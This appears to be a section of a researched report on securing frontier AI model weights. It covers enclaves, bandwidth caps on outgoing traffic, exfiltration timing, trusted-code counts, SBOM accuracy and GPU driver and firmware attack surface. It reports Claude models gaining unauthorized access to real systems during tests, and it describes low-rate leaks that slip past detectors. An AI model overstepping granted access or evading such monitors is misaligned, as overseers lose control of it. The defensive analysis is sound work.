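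### Trusting only the accelerator

In *ASCEND-CC* (2024), Dhar, Thorens and colleagues at Huawei and ETH Zurich changed the software of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that only the accelerator, and not the host's processor, ever has the plaintext weights. The change needed no new hardware. It is the most minimal kind of native support that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

The model's owner encrypts the weights and the programs that run on the accelerator, using a key shared only with that chip. The untrusted host copies the ciphertext into the accelerator's memory and gives the order to run the model. The accelerator's firmware then cuts off the host's access to that memory, and must confirm the cutoff before decryption can start. After each run, the firmware encrypts the output before letting the host read it.

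A hostile host could still try to add a task to the queue, such as one that copies weights to the output. To prevent this, the owner computes an authentication code, a short value that depends on a secret key, for the model's programs in their correct order. The customer who supplies the input computes another for the memory addresses where the programs start. The accelerator recomputes both codes and stops if either does not match.

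This design takes the host's operating system, driver, Python and PyTorch out of the TCB, including everything that NVIDIA's design keeps in the guest. In exchange, the accelerator's firmware now schedules tasks, controls memory access and does the encryption, and the accelerator's control processor boots a small Linux kernel of its own. Dhar and colleagues do not report how many lines of code this added. An outside operator could not install such changes alone, since the accelerator accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer.

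Inference with the larger models, versions of Meta's open Llama family, generally slowed by less than 0.1 percent. GPT-Neo, which has only 125 million parameters, slowed by 0.91 percent on inputs of 2,000 tokens and by 14 to 16 percent on inputs of 50 to 100 tokens, where encryption takes up a larger share of the running time. GPT-Neo also took 50 to 71 percent longer to load, although it normally loads in a quarter of a second.

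Much of the encryption work happens only once, when the model loads. At the accelerator's best decryption speed of 6.1 GB per second, each accelerator in the trillion-parameter example would take about 20 seconds to decrypt its 125 GB share, a minor delay for a model that stays in service for weeks. However, the tests used one accelerator with 32 GB of memory and models of up to 13 billion parameters, so they did not measure the slowdown from encrypting traffic between accelerators, which continues for as long as the model runs.

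The overhead of transfers between processor and GPU may fall. The H100's generation and Blackwell still relied on staging buffers and encryption in software when Gu and colleagues wrote their study. Newer processors and GPUs are meant to let a trusted GPU read the guest's private memory directly over a link that the hardware encrypts. Linux gained initial support for this in February 2026.

### Flawed enclaves and physical attacks

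NVIDIA's confidential mode is only as secure as the processor enclave beside it. An attacker who breaks into the guest virtual machine can read the decrypted shards before they reach the GPU and gains full power to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite twelve publications on flaws in AMD's and Intel's enclaves. Some of the attacks let a hostile host run a protected virtual machine one instruction at a time, and others leaked data that the processor was supposed to keep secret. Chip makers respond with firmware and microcode updates. Model owners then have to approve the new versions and stop releasing keys to the old ones.

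Physical attacks are harder to patch. NVIDIA says its confidential mode does not protect against them or against side channels. The mode does encrypt traffic on the PCIe link, so tapping that link yields ciphertext, but it does not cover opening the GPU's package to probe the memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to ruin the chip, because the memory sits under protective layers in the same package as the processor. That is some reassurance against a thief in a rented data center, but less against the most capable states, which may be able to try many times.

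RAND's 2024 benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 require more than commercial products offer. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize them, an enclave must resist physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must be created and kept inside the enclave, and the owner must specify, audit and sign all the code the enclave runs. Owners could meet the key requirement by running the key service in an enclave, though this is difficult when the enclave has no permanent storage. Auditing all the code is a problem for NVIDIA's customers because much of the GPU's firmware and CUDA is closed-source.

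Even an audited enclave has to let answers out, as does a partition behind a data diode. Anthropic says it may add outgoing bandwidth limits at its loader for the servers that hold plaintext weights.

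## The case for keeping the software and limiting what can leave

Some researchers would make a limit on outgoing traffic the main defense, rather than a backup for an enclave. They would leave PyTorch, the inference server and the GPU driver as they are, assume that an attacker already controls some of that code, and try to keep a terabyte of weights from leaving the building.

The argument starts with how hard it is to vouch for the software. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), RAND's Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure". He also described the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019. Attackers put a backdoor into the updates of a widely used software product, about 18,000 organizations installed it, and the attackers went undetected for roughly 14 months.

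Reviewers also have to keep up with the code. If a team needs three months to audit a release of vLLM, its engineers will probably be using a newer one by the time the audit is done. Containment doesn't depend on the audit, so engineers can update the inference server without waiting for one.

Weights are also unusually large compared with most data worth stealing. An email archive or password file can leave a network in seconds, hidden among ordinary traffic, but a terabyte of weights is hard to hide if total outgoing traffic is small. Defenders can measure that traffic even if they can't tell whether the code is safe.

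### A sandbox around the inference server

Edgeless Systems, a confidential computing company, designed its Continuum software on the assumption that nobody would review the inference code. That code, such as vLLM, comes from outside suppliers and changes frequently. In the documentation for version 1.0, the company says it is impractical to review the code regularly and include it in attestation.

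Continuum instead runs the inference code in a sandbox inside an enclave. A program normally sends a request to the operating system's kernel to use anything beyond its own memory, such as a file or a network connection. The sandbox, an open-source program called gVisor, intercepts these requests and handles most of them itself. The inference code cannot write to the disk or open its own network connections. It can communicate only with the GPU and a separate proxy program that encrypts everything passing between the server and its users.

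A hacked copy of vLLM in this sandbox would still hold the plaintext weights, but it could not upload them to an attacker's server. However, Edgeless Systems built the sandbox to protect users' data, and its protections are not enough for weights. The proxy encrypts each answer for the user who asked, which keeps outsiders from reading it, but a weight thief can open an account. The hacked server could then answer his questions with pieces of the model.

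*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) recommends letting a message out only if it matches a request that came in. This stops a hacked server from sending data unprompted, but a thief can keep sending requests, so defenders must also limit how much data can leave.

### A cap that the software cannot change

Thiergart and colleagues put that limit in hardware at the boundary of each Weight Enclave. They reason that a limit outside the software's control still works when an attacker has taken over every program inside unnoticed. They would also add monitoring and tests in which staff try to smuggle data out, and keep the limit in case those fail. They have not yet chosen a number, which would depend on the model's size and how long a theft would have to take to not be worth attempting.

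*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, sketches how a data center might enforce a limit on outgoing data. The outgoing cables would be physically unable to carry data above a low rate. Splitters on the optical fiber would feed several separate meters, some made with unusual manufacturing processes in case ordinary chips contain backdoors. Each meter could show its reading on an attached screen and have no internet connection for an attacker to exploit.

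Greenblatt is not a security specialist, and no expert had reviewed the post. He gave the scheme about a 25 percent chance of cheaply ensuring that a thief would have to break the data center's physical security, and upload limits about a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defense.

Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth in some form. *Activating ASL-3 protections* (2025) announced "preliminary" controls on traffic leaving the environments that hold the company's weights, and unusual bandwidth use can trigger a block. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker who had significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. In the full report, Anthropic called the control experimental, treated attacks by nation-states as out of scope, and described the limits as a step toward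 networks with no outside connection.

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it was skeptical such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its staff down, and it planned to put inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". The public roadmap doesn't mention bandwidth limits, but Anthropic redacts details that might help attackers, so readers can infer little from the omission about whether the limits have tightened since 2025.

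### How long a theft takes

The trillion-parameter model takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it out through a channel capped at one megabit (one million bits) per second would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Storing the weights at half the size would halve that time, and using ten channels with the same cap would cut it to a tenth.

An attacker can also shrink the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing small models at least 16-fold with little lasting damage, because repairing the model afterward is practical for a thief but not for an operator. If 16-fold compression worked on the two-byte version of the trillion-parameter model, it would reduce the weights to 125 GB.

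A delay helps only if someone is looking for the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The last column below uses their formula with an illustrative 5 percent daily chance of detection.

| Size of the stolen copy | Channels of 1 Mbit/s | Time to leave | Chance of finishing undetected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
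| 1 TB | 1 | 93 days | 1% |
| 500 GB | 1 | 46 days | 9% |
| 125 GB | 1 | 12 days | 55% |
| 1 TB | 10 | 9 days | 62% |
| 500 GB | 10 | 5 days | 79% |

The table assumes the attacker can fill the whole channel with weights. In practice the weights would have to share the channel with real answers or replace them, and users would notice if the answers turned to nonsense.

Capping each server's outbound traffic separately doesn't work for a large service. Rinberg and colleagues describe a theft in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the model. Each share would be 100 megabytes, which a server could send in 13 minutes under a 1 Mbit/s cap. The cap therefore has to apply to the total traffic leaving the site, and it has to be high enough for the service to work.

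Greenblatt estimated that GPT-4 was producing about 2 trillion tokens every six months, extrapolating from a public remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman. At 16 bits per token, about enough to pick one token from a typical vocabulary, this averages 2 Mbit/s. He proposes reducing this traffic with a weaker model whose theft the developer could accept. Copies of the weaker model run inside and outside the boundary, and the inner site sends out only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions. In a small experiment by his colleague Fabien Roger, this took less than 1 bit per token, which would reduce the GPT-4 estimate to about an eighth of a megabit per second.

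The compression software doesn't have to be trusted, because the cap applies to whatever it sends. But the estimate is from 2024 and covers only text. Images, audio and video need far more bandwidth, and if a company's daily output is as large as its model, it can't set a cap that keeps the weights from leaking for months without cutting off its customers.

Thiergart and colleagues say that the weights must be much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that an organization that can't meet this condition needs other controls. Their primary case is a lab that uses its best model mostly for its own research, which is much easier to fit under an output cap than a popular chatbot. They suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside and sending out only conclusions, or only an experiment plan that a weaker model outside could carry out.

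### The trusted code that containment adds

Containment lets an operator make a limited guarantee about what leaves without including the inference server in the TCB. A guarantee that weights can't leave faster than a set rate depends on the rate limiter and on there being no other way out. A BMC with its own network connection would be another way out, so the operator has to put that connection behind the limiter too. A guarantee that nothing leaves except answers to users' requests depends on the sandbox and the proxy as well.

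| Component | What it does | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | Keeps the inference code away from the disk and network | The code can open its own connections, up to the cap |
| Kernel and GPU driver under the sandbox | Carry out the requests that the sandbox lets through | Control of the node, including the sandbox |
| Encryption proxy | Encrypts traffic between the server and users | A way to send any data out, up to the cap |
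| Limiter | Holds outgoing traffic to a set rate | Theft at the full speed of the link |
| Limiter's management interface | Sets the rate | The same, by changing a setting |

Edgeless Systems' documentation does not give line counts for the sandbox or the proxy. Thiergart and colleagues specify what the limiter must achieve but leave the design open, so its size would depend on the implementation. A limiter could be very simple, since it only has to count traffic and hold back the excess. A sandbox is harder to keep small because it has to imitate enough of an operating system for ordinary programs to run.

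The sandbox also leaves old code exposed to attack, because the inference server needs the GPU and some of its requests must reach the GPU driver. A flaw in the driver could give an attacker control of the kernel. The sandbox therefore still depends on much of the 1.5 million lines of kernel and driver code that Honeycomb was designed to avoid trusting. The physical cap doesn't depend on that code, because an attacker who controls the kernel still has to send the weights through the same narrow link.

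The management interface needs as much protection as the limiter itself. An attacker who uses it to raise the rate from 1 Mbit/s to 10 Gbit/s can copy out the whole model in 13 minutes without breaking the limiter. A link that physically cannot go faster avoids the problem, but the operator must replace it whenever legitimate traffic outgrows it.

A configuration mistake can break containment without any attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The models reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. The incidents didn't involve stolen weights, but a badly configured sandbox or limiter could fail in the same way.

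### Work that does not fit under the cap

The nodes of a cluster can communicate at full speed as long as the whole cluster is inside the boundary. The cap becomes a problem when the developer has a legitimate reason to move weights out. Sending a new version of the trillion-parameter model from a training site to an inference site would take 93 days at 1 Mbit/s, and the developer might well have a newer version by then.

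Thiergart and colleagues propose moving such transfers to encrypted physical media and allowing no direct network connection between enclaves. This works well for occasional updates. A courier who delivers a 1 TB drive in a day moves data as fast as a 93 Mbit/s link. The tool that writes the drive then becomes part of the TCB, because an attacker who controlled it could encrypt a copy with their own key.

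Training one model across several sites is much harder, because the sites have to keep exchanging corrections to the weights, and a full set of corrections has as many numbers as the model. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rule. The only alternative they mention, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with couriers carrying the corrections between sites once a day. A developer with a single very large site would lose little, but one that had spread its chips across the country might have to reorganize its training or give up the cap.

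Answers to users can carry hidden pieces of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, at a provider that sends out about 1 TB of answers a day, checking the answers against the model would increase the time needed to steal 1 TB of weights from about a day to more than 200 days.

An attacker inside the boundary could also do harm without taking the weights. Redwood Research raises the possibility that he could run the model without monitoring on the developer's own computers. He could also steal algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model, which RAND notes can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as a conversation or a visible screen. Checking the model's answers doesn't reliably prevent small leaks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that some attacks sending a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. That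 rate is too slow for bulk theft but enough to leak a small secret.

The most valuable small secret may be the key that decrypts the weights. A typical key is 256 bits and would pass through a 1 Mbit/s cap in about a quarter of a millisecond. An attacker who already has the 200 encrypted shards, perhaps from a backup or the object store, needs to take out only the key. An operator who relies on a cap therefore has to guard the encrypted copies almost as carefully as the plaintext, or keep the key where the inference server can't read it.

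## How trusted code is counted

Donaldson's and ARIA's counts of the seL4 kernel differ by only 600 lines, which a different version or a slightly different counting rule could explain. For the software on an AI node, the choice of counting rule can change the answer by a factor of twenty or more. Nevo's "billions of lines" came from an article about Google's company-wide repository. Mai and colleagues counted only the relevant parts of Linux and AMD's driver, and they included Rust's standard runtime in their own system's total, which more than doubled it. Comparing the old software's whole repository with the finished build of a smaller replacement shows an enormous reduction, but part of it comes only from counting the two differently.

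### What counts as a line

A physical source line is a line of a program that contains something other than blank space and comments. The free tools cloc and SLOCCount count these lines. cloc reports blank lines, comment lines and source lines separately. It searches every file below a given directory, according to Debian's *cloc(1)*, so the total includes any tests, examples and code for other chips in that directory. It skips duplicate files and files it does not recognize as code.

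David Wheeler originally wrote SLOCCount to measure a whole Linux distribution (Wheeler, 2004, *SLOCCount User's Guide*). It identifies source files automatically and misses code in languages it does not support. Users can choose whether it counts duplicate files and automatically generated code, and this choice matters for GPU drivers.

A logical line is one complete statement, however the programmer lays it out. A function call with eight inputs is one logical line, but it may take up one physical line or ten, depending on the project's formatting rules. SLOCCount reports only physical lines. *SW Size Measurement*, a framework for counting source statements, provides a checklist for recording how declarations, compiler directives, comments and generated code were treated. People who quote a line count rarely have this framework in mind, and tools differ even on which files they count as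 code. A code browser run by DragonFly BSD, an operating system project, lists 14,290 lines of code in the main script of cloc version 1.90 (2021) and another 2,772 in its README file, which is documentation.

### Four sizes for one component

A repository is the full set of files developers use to build a program, usually including tests, examples and support for many processors. Anyone can download an open-source project and run cloc on it, so the repository's line count is the easiest figure to publish.

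A build turns some of those files into a runnable program. Build settings select the processor and the features, and in C they can remove individual lines from a file. Counting compiled lines requires repeating the build and recording which lines the compiler kept, and the count holds only for that configuration. Python programs mostly skip this step, and their nearest equivalent is the set of packages the operator installs.

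The operating system loads only part of the installed code into memory at run time. Linux keeps a list of the library files each running program has loaded, and Python keeps a list of the modules it has imported. Programs can also load code that was never in the build. An inference server may fetch a plugin after starting up, and PyTorch can generate and compile new GPU programs while a model is running.

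Reached code is the part that executes. A coverage tool finds it by running the program on sample work and recording each line that executes. This undercounts for security purposes, because an attacker can send input that no tester thought of. Static analysis estimates what could execute by following every call from the points where input enters, without running the program. It usually overcounts because it includes paths that no real input can take. It can also miss code when a program looks up a function by name at run time, as Python programs often do.

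The table describes an invented library with 1,000,000 lines in its repository. The build for one type of server compiles 300,000 of them, a running inference node loads 120,000, and a day of ordinary requests reaches 40,000. The table also gives the effort to verify each amount of code at seL4's rate, which is probably optimistic for the larger amounts.

| Count | Lines (invented) | Person-years to verify | A conclusion someone could draw |
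| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repository | 1,000,000 | 2,900 | Nobody can check this project, so replace it |
| Compiled | 300,000 | 870 | The build settings already leave out 70 percent |
| Loaded | 120,000 | 350 | An intruder in the program finds this much code in memory |
| Reached | 40,000 | 120 | The job needs 4 percent of the project, so a rewrite is realistic |

The reached count is the best guide to what a rewrite would need to contain, but it is a poor measure of the existing program's safety because the other 260,000 compiled lines are still on the machine. If they include a decoder for a rare image format, an attacker can send an image in that format even if no customer sent one that day. If the component runs inside the operating system's kernel, a flaw in any line the attacker can trigger may expose the plaintext shards.

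The repository count greatly overstates the amount of code in the running program, but it is the relevant count if the threat is tampering before the build. In 2024 developers discovered that an attacker had hidden a backdoor for XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used across Linux, in files that looked like test data. A build script put the backdoor into the finished library. A count of compiled source lines would have left out those files.

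### Packages that bring other packages

A line count for a single project leaves out the code it borrows. Developers publish software in units called packages, and each package has a manifest, a file that lists the other packages it needs. A dependency graph shows packages as points and these needs as arrows. vLLM's manifest lists PyTorch, so PyTorch is a direct dependency. PyTorch's manifest lists SymPy, an algebra library, and SymPy's lists mpmath, an arithmetic library. Both are transitive dependencies of vLLM, meaning it reaches them through other packages. An operator may never have heard of mpmath, but once something in the inference server imports it, mpmath runs in the same process as the plaintext weights, with the same access to them as the server's own code.

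The graph can differ between two installations of the same program. Manifests may list extras, groups of packages that the installer adds only on request, for example to support audio. They may also give a range of acceptable versions, or no version, and leave the choice to the installer. Installing from the same manifest a month later can therefore bring in different code. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, including the transitive ones.

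Python packages can also include compiled libraries written in C, C++ or CUDA. NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays of numbers, commonly comes with a copy of OpenBLAS, a library for matrix arithmetic. The package graph shows NumPy but not OpenBLAS, and a count of NumPy's own files would also miss it. Compiled libraries can contain memory errors that are rare in pure Python. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Pillow, an image library whose C components can have buffer overflows.

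### What an SBOM records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, their versions and the dependencies between them. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security nonprofit OWASP. CycloneDX added a component type for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added separate profiles for AI models and datasets in 2024. These record details such as a model's type, training data, measured performance and known limitations. A buyer could use them to learn which model a product contains, but not which programs can read its weights.

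The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in July with the NSA, the FBI and fifteen foreign agencies. Of its 17 data fields, eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer and hash, and nine describe the SBOM itself. The 2021 version covered only top-level dependencies, but the new one covers transitive ones too. SBOM authors should also mark missing information as either unknown or deliberately withheld.

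The guidance creates no new legal requirements. According to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, a White House budget office memo of January 2026 allows federal agencies to demand SBOMs by contract but does not require it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

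CISA added no fields for AI and referred readers to guidance that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had issued in May. The G7 elements are voluntary and fall into seven clusters. TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* lists these as metadata, system properties, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The infrastructure cluster comes closest to the software around the weights, since it covers the physical and virtual infrastructure that an AI system requires.

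One of CISA's new fields records whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build, which helps in interpreting a component count. A more detailed scheme from CISA and its German counterpart, BSI, has six stages: design, source, build, analyzed, deployed and runtime. A source SBOM corresponds roughly to the repository, a build or analyzed SBOM to the compiled program, and a runtime SBOM to the loaded code. No stage corresponds to the code that requests actually reach.

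An SBOM with every field filled in would still omit much of what matters for weight theft, because it has no fields for a component's privilege or the amount of code it contains. The Linux kernel gets the same kind of entry as a library that formats dates, so nobody could use the list alone to sort components into weight-holding, weight-reaching and ciphertext-only code.

Build tools can also be left out, because CISA defines a dependency as something a component needs in order to operate, and a finished program can run without its compiler. Both formats can record build information, but the minimum fields do not include it. Reichmann and colleagues describe XcodeGhost, in which an altered copy of Apple's development software inserted malicious code into apps built with it. For closed firmware, an operator can record a name, version and hash, but only the vendor can list the components inside.

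### How accurate the lists are

CISA justifies its stricter wording by saying that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". CISA wants organizations to be able to conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect them if the SBOM does not list the vulnerable component. Recent tests on Python, the main language of AI software, suggest that this conclusion would often be wrong.

Two studies compared SBOMs made by automatic tools with lists that the researchers built themselves. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 Python repositories with 660 packages, and *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined 200. Precision is the share of listed packages that belong on the list, and recall is the share of the real packages that the tool found. Three tools appear in both studies.

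| SBOM tool | Precision, Wang and colleagues | Recall, Wang and colleagues | Precision, Bhuiyan and colleagues | Recall, Bhuiyan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 74% | 59% | 34% | 57% |
| Microsoft | 15% | 24% | 44% | 66% |
| Syft | 18% | 12% | 13% | 34% |

No tool in either study found more than about two-thirds of the packages. ScanCode, which only Wang and colleagues tested, found none. GitHub's scores in their study are based on only 36 repositories.

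GitHub's tool did best in one study and Microsoft's in the other, possibly because the researchers disagreed about which packages to count as dependencies. Wang and colleagues read each project's files and import statements and checked the results by hand. Bhuiyan and colleagues installed each project and recorded every package that was installed, so a tool that lists many transitive packages would do better on their test. Wang and colleagues also limited their test to repositories under 10 MB, far smaller than PyTorch's, so their percentages may not apply to an inference node.

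Much of the problem comes from how Python developers declare their dependencies. Wang and colleagues found no explicit version for 74 percent of the packages. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 9,575 Python entries without a version in GitHub's SBOMs and traced 62 percent to developers who had named the package in a requirements file without giving a version. An SBOM without versions is of limited use because a vulnerability usually affects only some versions of a package.

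Lock files help a great deal in counting dependencies. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), Syft and a similar tool, Trivy, found all 1,997 dependencies recorded in 65 Python lock files. However, the study used the lock files themselves as the correct answer, so the result shows that the tools read lock files correctly, but not whether the files list everything that runs.

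Reichmann and colleagues tested that point with small programs whose contents they knew. They ran five tools on 45 tests in six languages, each of which added a component in a different way. The tools found most of the packages that a package manager had installed. None detected a component copied into the project as a source file, or a program's calls to the C system library. An inference server written in Python relies on compiled libraries for nearly all its arithmetic, so an SBOM is probably least complete for the software that handles the weights most directly.

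Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a component. Reichmann and colleagues point out that a US executive order counts system libraries, while the US government's 2021 guidance does not. BSI's definition includes code that a program loads while running, but the Cyber Resilience Act's does not. Reichmann and colleagues propose counting any outside code that ships with a product in executable form or runs with it, since any such code can introduce a vulnerability. That definition suits weight security well, although none of the tools they tested can yet find everything it covers.

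The lists also depend on the tool. Pairs of tools agreed on an average of only 10 percent of Python packages in October 2024 and 8 percent a year later, according to Wang and colleagues. Average agreement between each tool and its own version from a year earlier was 47 percent. Updating the SBOM tool could therefore change the number of components listed even if the server stayed the same.

### Software without source code

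With closed software such as NVIDIA's GPU firmware and much of CUDA, outsiders can only measure the finished files or observe how they behave.

File size is the easiest thing to measure, but it is hard to convert into lines of code. A GPU library may hold several copies of the same program, one for each generation of chips, as well as large tables of data. A compiler can also make a file bigger without any change to the source, for instance by copying short functions into every place that uses them.

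Function counts measure the amount of code more closely. An analyst runs a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code back into readable instructions, and counts the functions it finds. Vendors often remove the functions' names, so the disassembler has to infer where some begin and end. The method fails if the vendor has encrypted the file.

An analyst can also count interfaces, the commands or memory addresses through which outside software can reach a closed component. Gu and colleagues did something similar when they scanned the H100's register window and found that confidential mode closes most of it. Their count doesn't measure how much firmware lies behind the positions that stay open, though, and one complicated command may be more dangerous than hundreds of simple ones.

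### The counting rules

The inventory tables contain only published figures. Each figure is listed with its date, the tool that produced it and the software version, with a note where the publisher omitted any of these. Line counts cover the whole repository unless the publisher states otherwise, and file sizes are left in bytes. If nobody has published a figure, the entry reads "no published count", but the component may still be larger than an open-source one with a million lines.

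## Operating system, GPU driver and firmware

Almost every privileged program on an inference node can read the plaintext weights, but few need them. Like the baseboard management controller (BMC), most of these programs are weight-reaching code because their jobs give them the power to read or replace almost everything else on the machine.

### Linux and the hypervisor

Most AI servers run Linux. The kernel can read every program's memory and keeps copies of recently read files in its own memory, so it holds plaintext weights on any node that reads unencrypted shards from disk. No single company supplies the kernel. More than 2,000 developers contributed to version 7.1, and a distributor such as Canonical or Red Hat builds and signs the copy an operator installs.

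In June 2026, sk of OSTechNix ran four tools to count the lines in the first release candidate of Linux 7.2 (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*). cloc found 30.5 million lines of code, and two similar tools found about 32.4 million, mostly because cloc doesn't recognize Device Tree files, which describe hardware, by default. The 43 million figure includes every line of every file, with comments, blank lines and documentation. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) attributes that figure to cloc, but cloc gave sk only 40.4 million lines even with comments and blanks.

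A single server uses a small part of this. When the kernel passed 40 million lines in January 2025, more than half of it was drivers, according to Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. Most of those drivers support devices that an AI server doesn't have, and the kernel usually loads a driver only when it finds the matching device. The closest thing to a count for one GPU server is Mai and colleagues' 2023 figure for Honeycomb, which covers the relevant parts of Linux and AMD's driver. It is about 1.5 million lines, a twentieth of cloc's total.

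The kernel also changes faster than anyone could verify it. It grew by about 563,000 lines between version 7.1 and the first release candidate for 7.2, even though developers were also removing old drivers. Proving the added code correct at the rate achieved for seL4 would take about 1,600 person-years. Only 0.4 percent of the code is in Rust, a safer language.

On a virtual machine, the hypervisor is another layer that can access the weights unless confidential computing prevents it. A common open-source combination is KVM, which is part of Linux, and QEMU, which emulates the virtual machine's devices. When Amazon's engineers described their own smaller alternative, Firecracker, in 2020, they put QEMU at more than 1.4 million lines of code and KVM at another 120,000. Firecracker had about 50,000, mainly because it emulates very few devices. Amazon designed it for short-lived cloud functions,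 not for machines that need direct access to GPUs. The large cloud companies run hypervisors they have modified or written themselves, so these counts may not apply to a rented GPU server.

### Containers and the orchestrator's agent

Operators usually run an inference server in a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs and restricts which parts of the machine it can access. Containers share the host's kernel, so they are lighter than virtual machines, but a hacked program that exploits a flaw in that kernel could reach everything else on the node.

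Starting a container takes several programs. In a Kubernetes cluster, an agent called the kubelet receives the instruction to run the inference server. It uses a container runtime, commonly containerd, to download the package, and containerd calls a smaller tool, runc, to restrict the container. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit then makes the GPU and the matching driver libraries available inside the container. These programs normally run with full administrator rights on the host, so they can read the inference server's memory or start another program beside it. The kubelet also delivers passwords and keys to containers, including the decryption key for the 200 shards if an operator stores it as an ordinary Kubernetes secret.

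Kubernetes, containerd, runc and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit are all open source. The first three have many corporate contributors, while the toolkit comes from NVIDIA. NVIDIA also supplies the next level up in clusters that use Slurm, since it bought Slurm's main developer, SchedMD, in December 2025. Most of this code is in Go, which prevents many memory errors, so its serious flaws tend to be mistakes about what to trust. For example, a tool with administrator rights may act on a setting that the container's author controls.

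Guo and Tomlinson warn of breakout attacks, in which an attacker escapes from a container or virtual machine and reaches the host or neighboring memory. An operator can remove the neighbors by giving the whole node to one model. Escaping would still help an attacker who has hacked the inference server, which already has the weights, because the attacker could then bypass any network restrictions that the host enforces.

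### How the GPU driver controls access to memory

GPU programs use virtual memory addresses, which the GPU translates to physical addresses by looking them up in a page table. Suppose an inference server and a small monitoring program share one GPU. Both may use virtual address 4,096, but each has its own page table, which maps that address to a different physical location. The monitoring program can't read the server's weights because no entry in its page table maps to them.

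The part of the driver in the operating system kernel allocates those tables, creates the mappings and keeps processes apart, according to *GPUBreach* (2026), a paper on attacks against GPU memory. With 2 MB pages, one accelerator's 125 GB share of the model needs about 60,000 entries. The driver could copy any of them into another program's table, so an attacker who controls the driver can reach the weights without touching the inference server.

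The kernel part of NVIDIA's driver has five modules. The core module manages the GPU, the second moves data between host and GPU memory on demand, and the third lets network cards reach GPU memory. The other two handle displays, which an inference server doesn't need. Most of this code can reach the weights without holding them, but the second module holds plaintext when it moves weights.

The other part of the driver is a closed library that runs inside the application as part of CUDA. It shares the inference server's memory and handles plaintext weights. Gu and colleagues found that it contacts the kernel modules mainly at startup, when it opens a channel to the GPU or fetches keys, and when it cleans up memory. Between those moments it writes commands into queues that the GPU reads directly. Much of what happens to the weights during transfers therefore bypasses the code that outsiders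 can read, and researchers have to reconstruct it. Gu and colleagues did so by watching the library's calls, while *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) works from the commands the driver sends to the GPU.

NVIDIA began publishing the source of its kernel modules in 2022, starting with driver release 515, under licenses that let anyone change and redistribute them. It still offers a proprietary version for some older GPUs. According to NVIDIA, both versions come from the same underlying source, but only the open one supports Blackwell and later chips and works with confidential computing. Both versions use the same closed application library, so outsiders can audit the source of the kernel modules used in confidential mode but not that of the library.

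NVIDIA produces the published source for its open modules by processing a code base shared with its proprietary drivers, according to the release 530 notes reproduced on SourceForge. The modules must run with the GPU firmware and application library from the same release. An operator can edit the modules, but updating them to a newer version also means accepting new closed code.

The only line count for NVIDIA's open GPU kernel modules comes from a personal blog. *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis* (2025) reports about 935,000 lines in version 580.95.05, including more than 85,000 for displays, but doesn't name a counting tool. It also lists one file at 159,862 lines inside a module listed at only 38,762, so the larger number is probably the file's size in bytes. The total is plausible but rough, and it includes code for nine GPU generations, of which a given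 server uses one.

### Driver functions that moved into firmware

NVIDIA could open-source its kernel modules partly because it had moved much of their work to firmware on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor included in its GPUs since the Turing generation of 2018. The kernel modules send requests to the GSP firmware, which initializes the GPU and manages its resources.

threedots.ovh, a technical blog, measured the change in 2022 on driver 515.43.04. The main closed component of the proprietary kernel driver took up 44 MB, and its counterpart in the open driver took up 6.3 MB. The GSP firmware was a separate file of 39 MB. The sizes nearly add up, which makes it tempting to conclude that 38 MB of driver code moved into the GPU. However, the 44 MB also included firmware for other processors on the GPU. The GSP file's own list of sections shows about 9.7 MB of executable code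 and 29 MB of data, so three-quarters of the file isn't code at all. The measurement also predates Blackwell.

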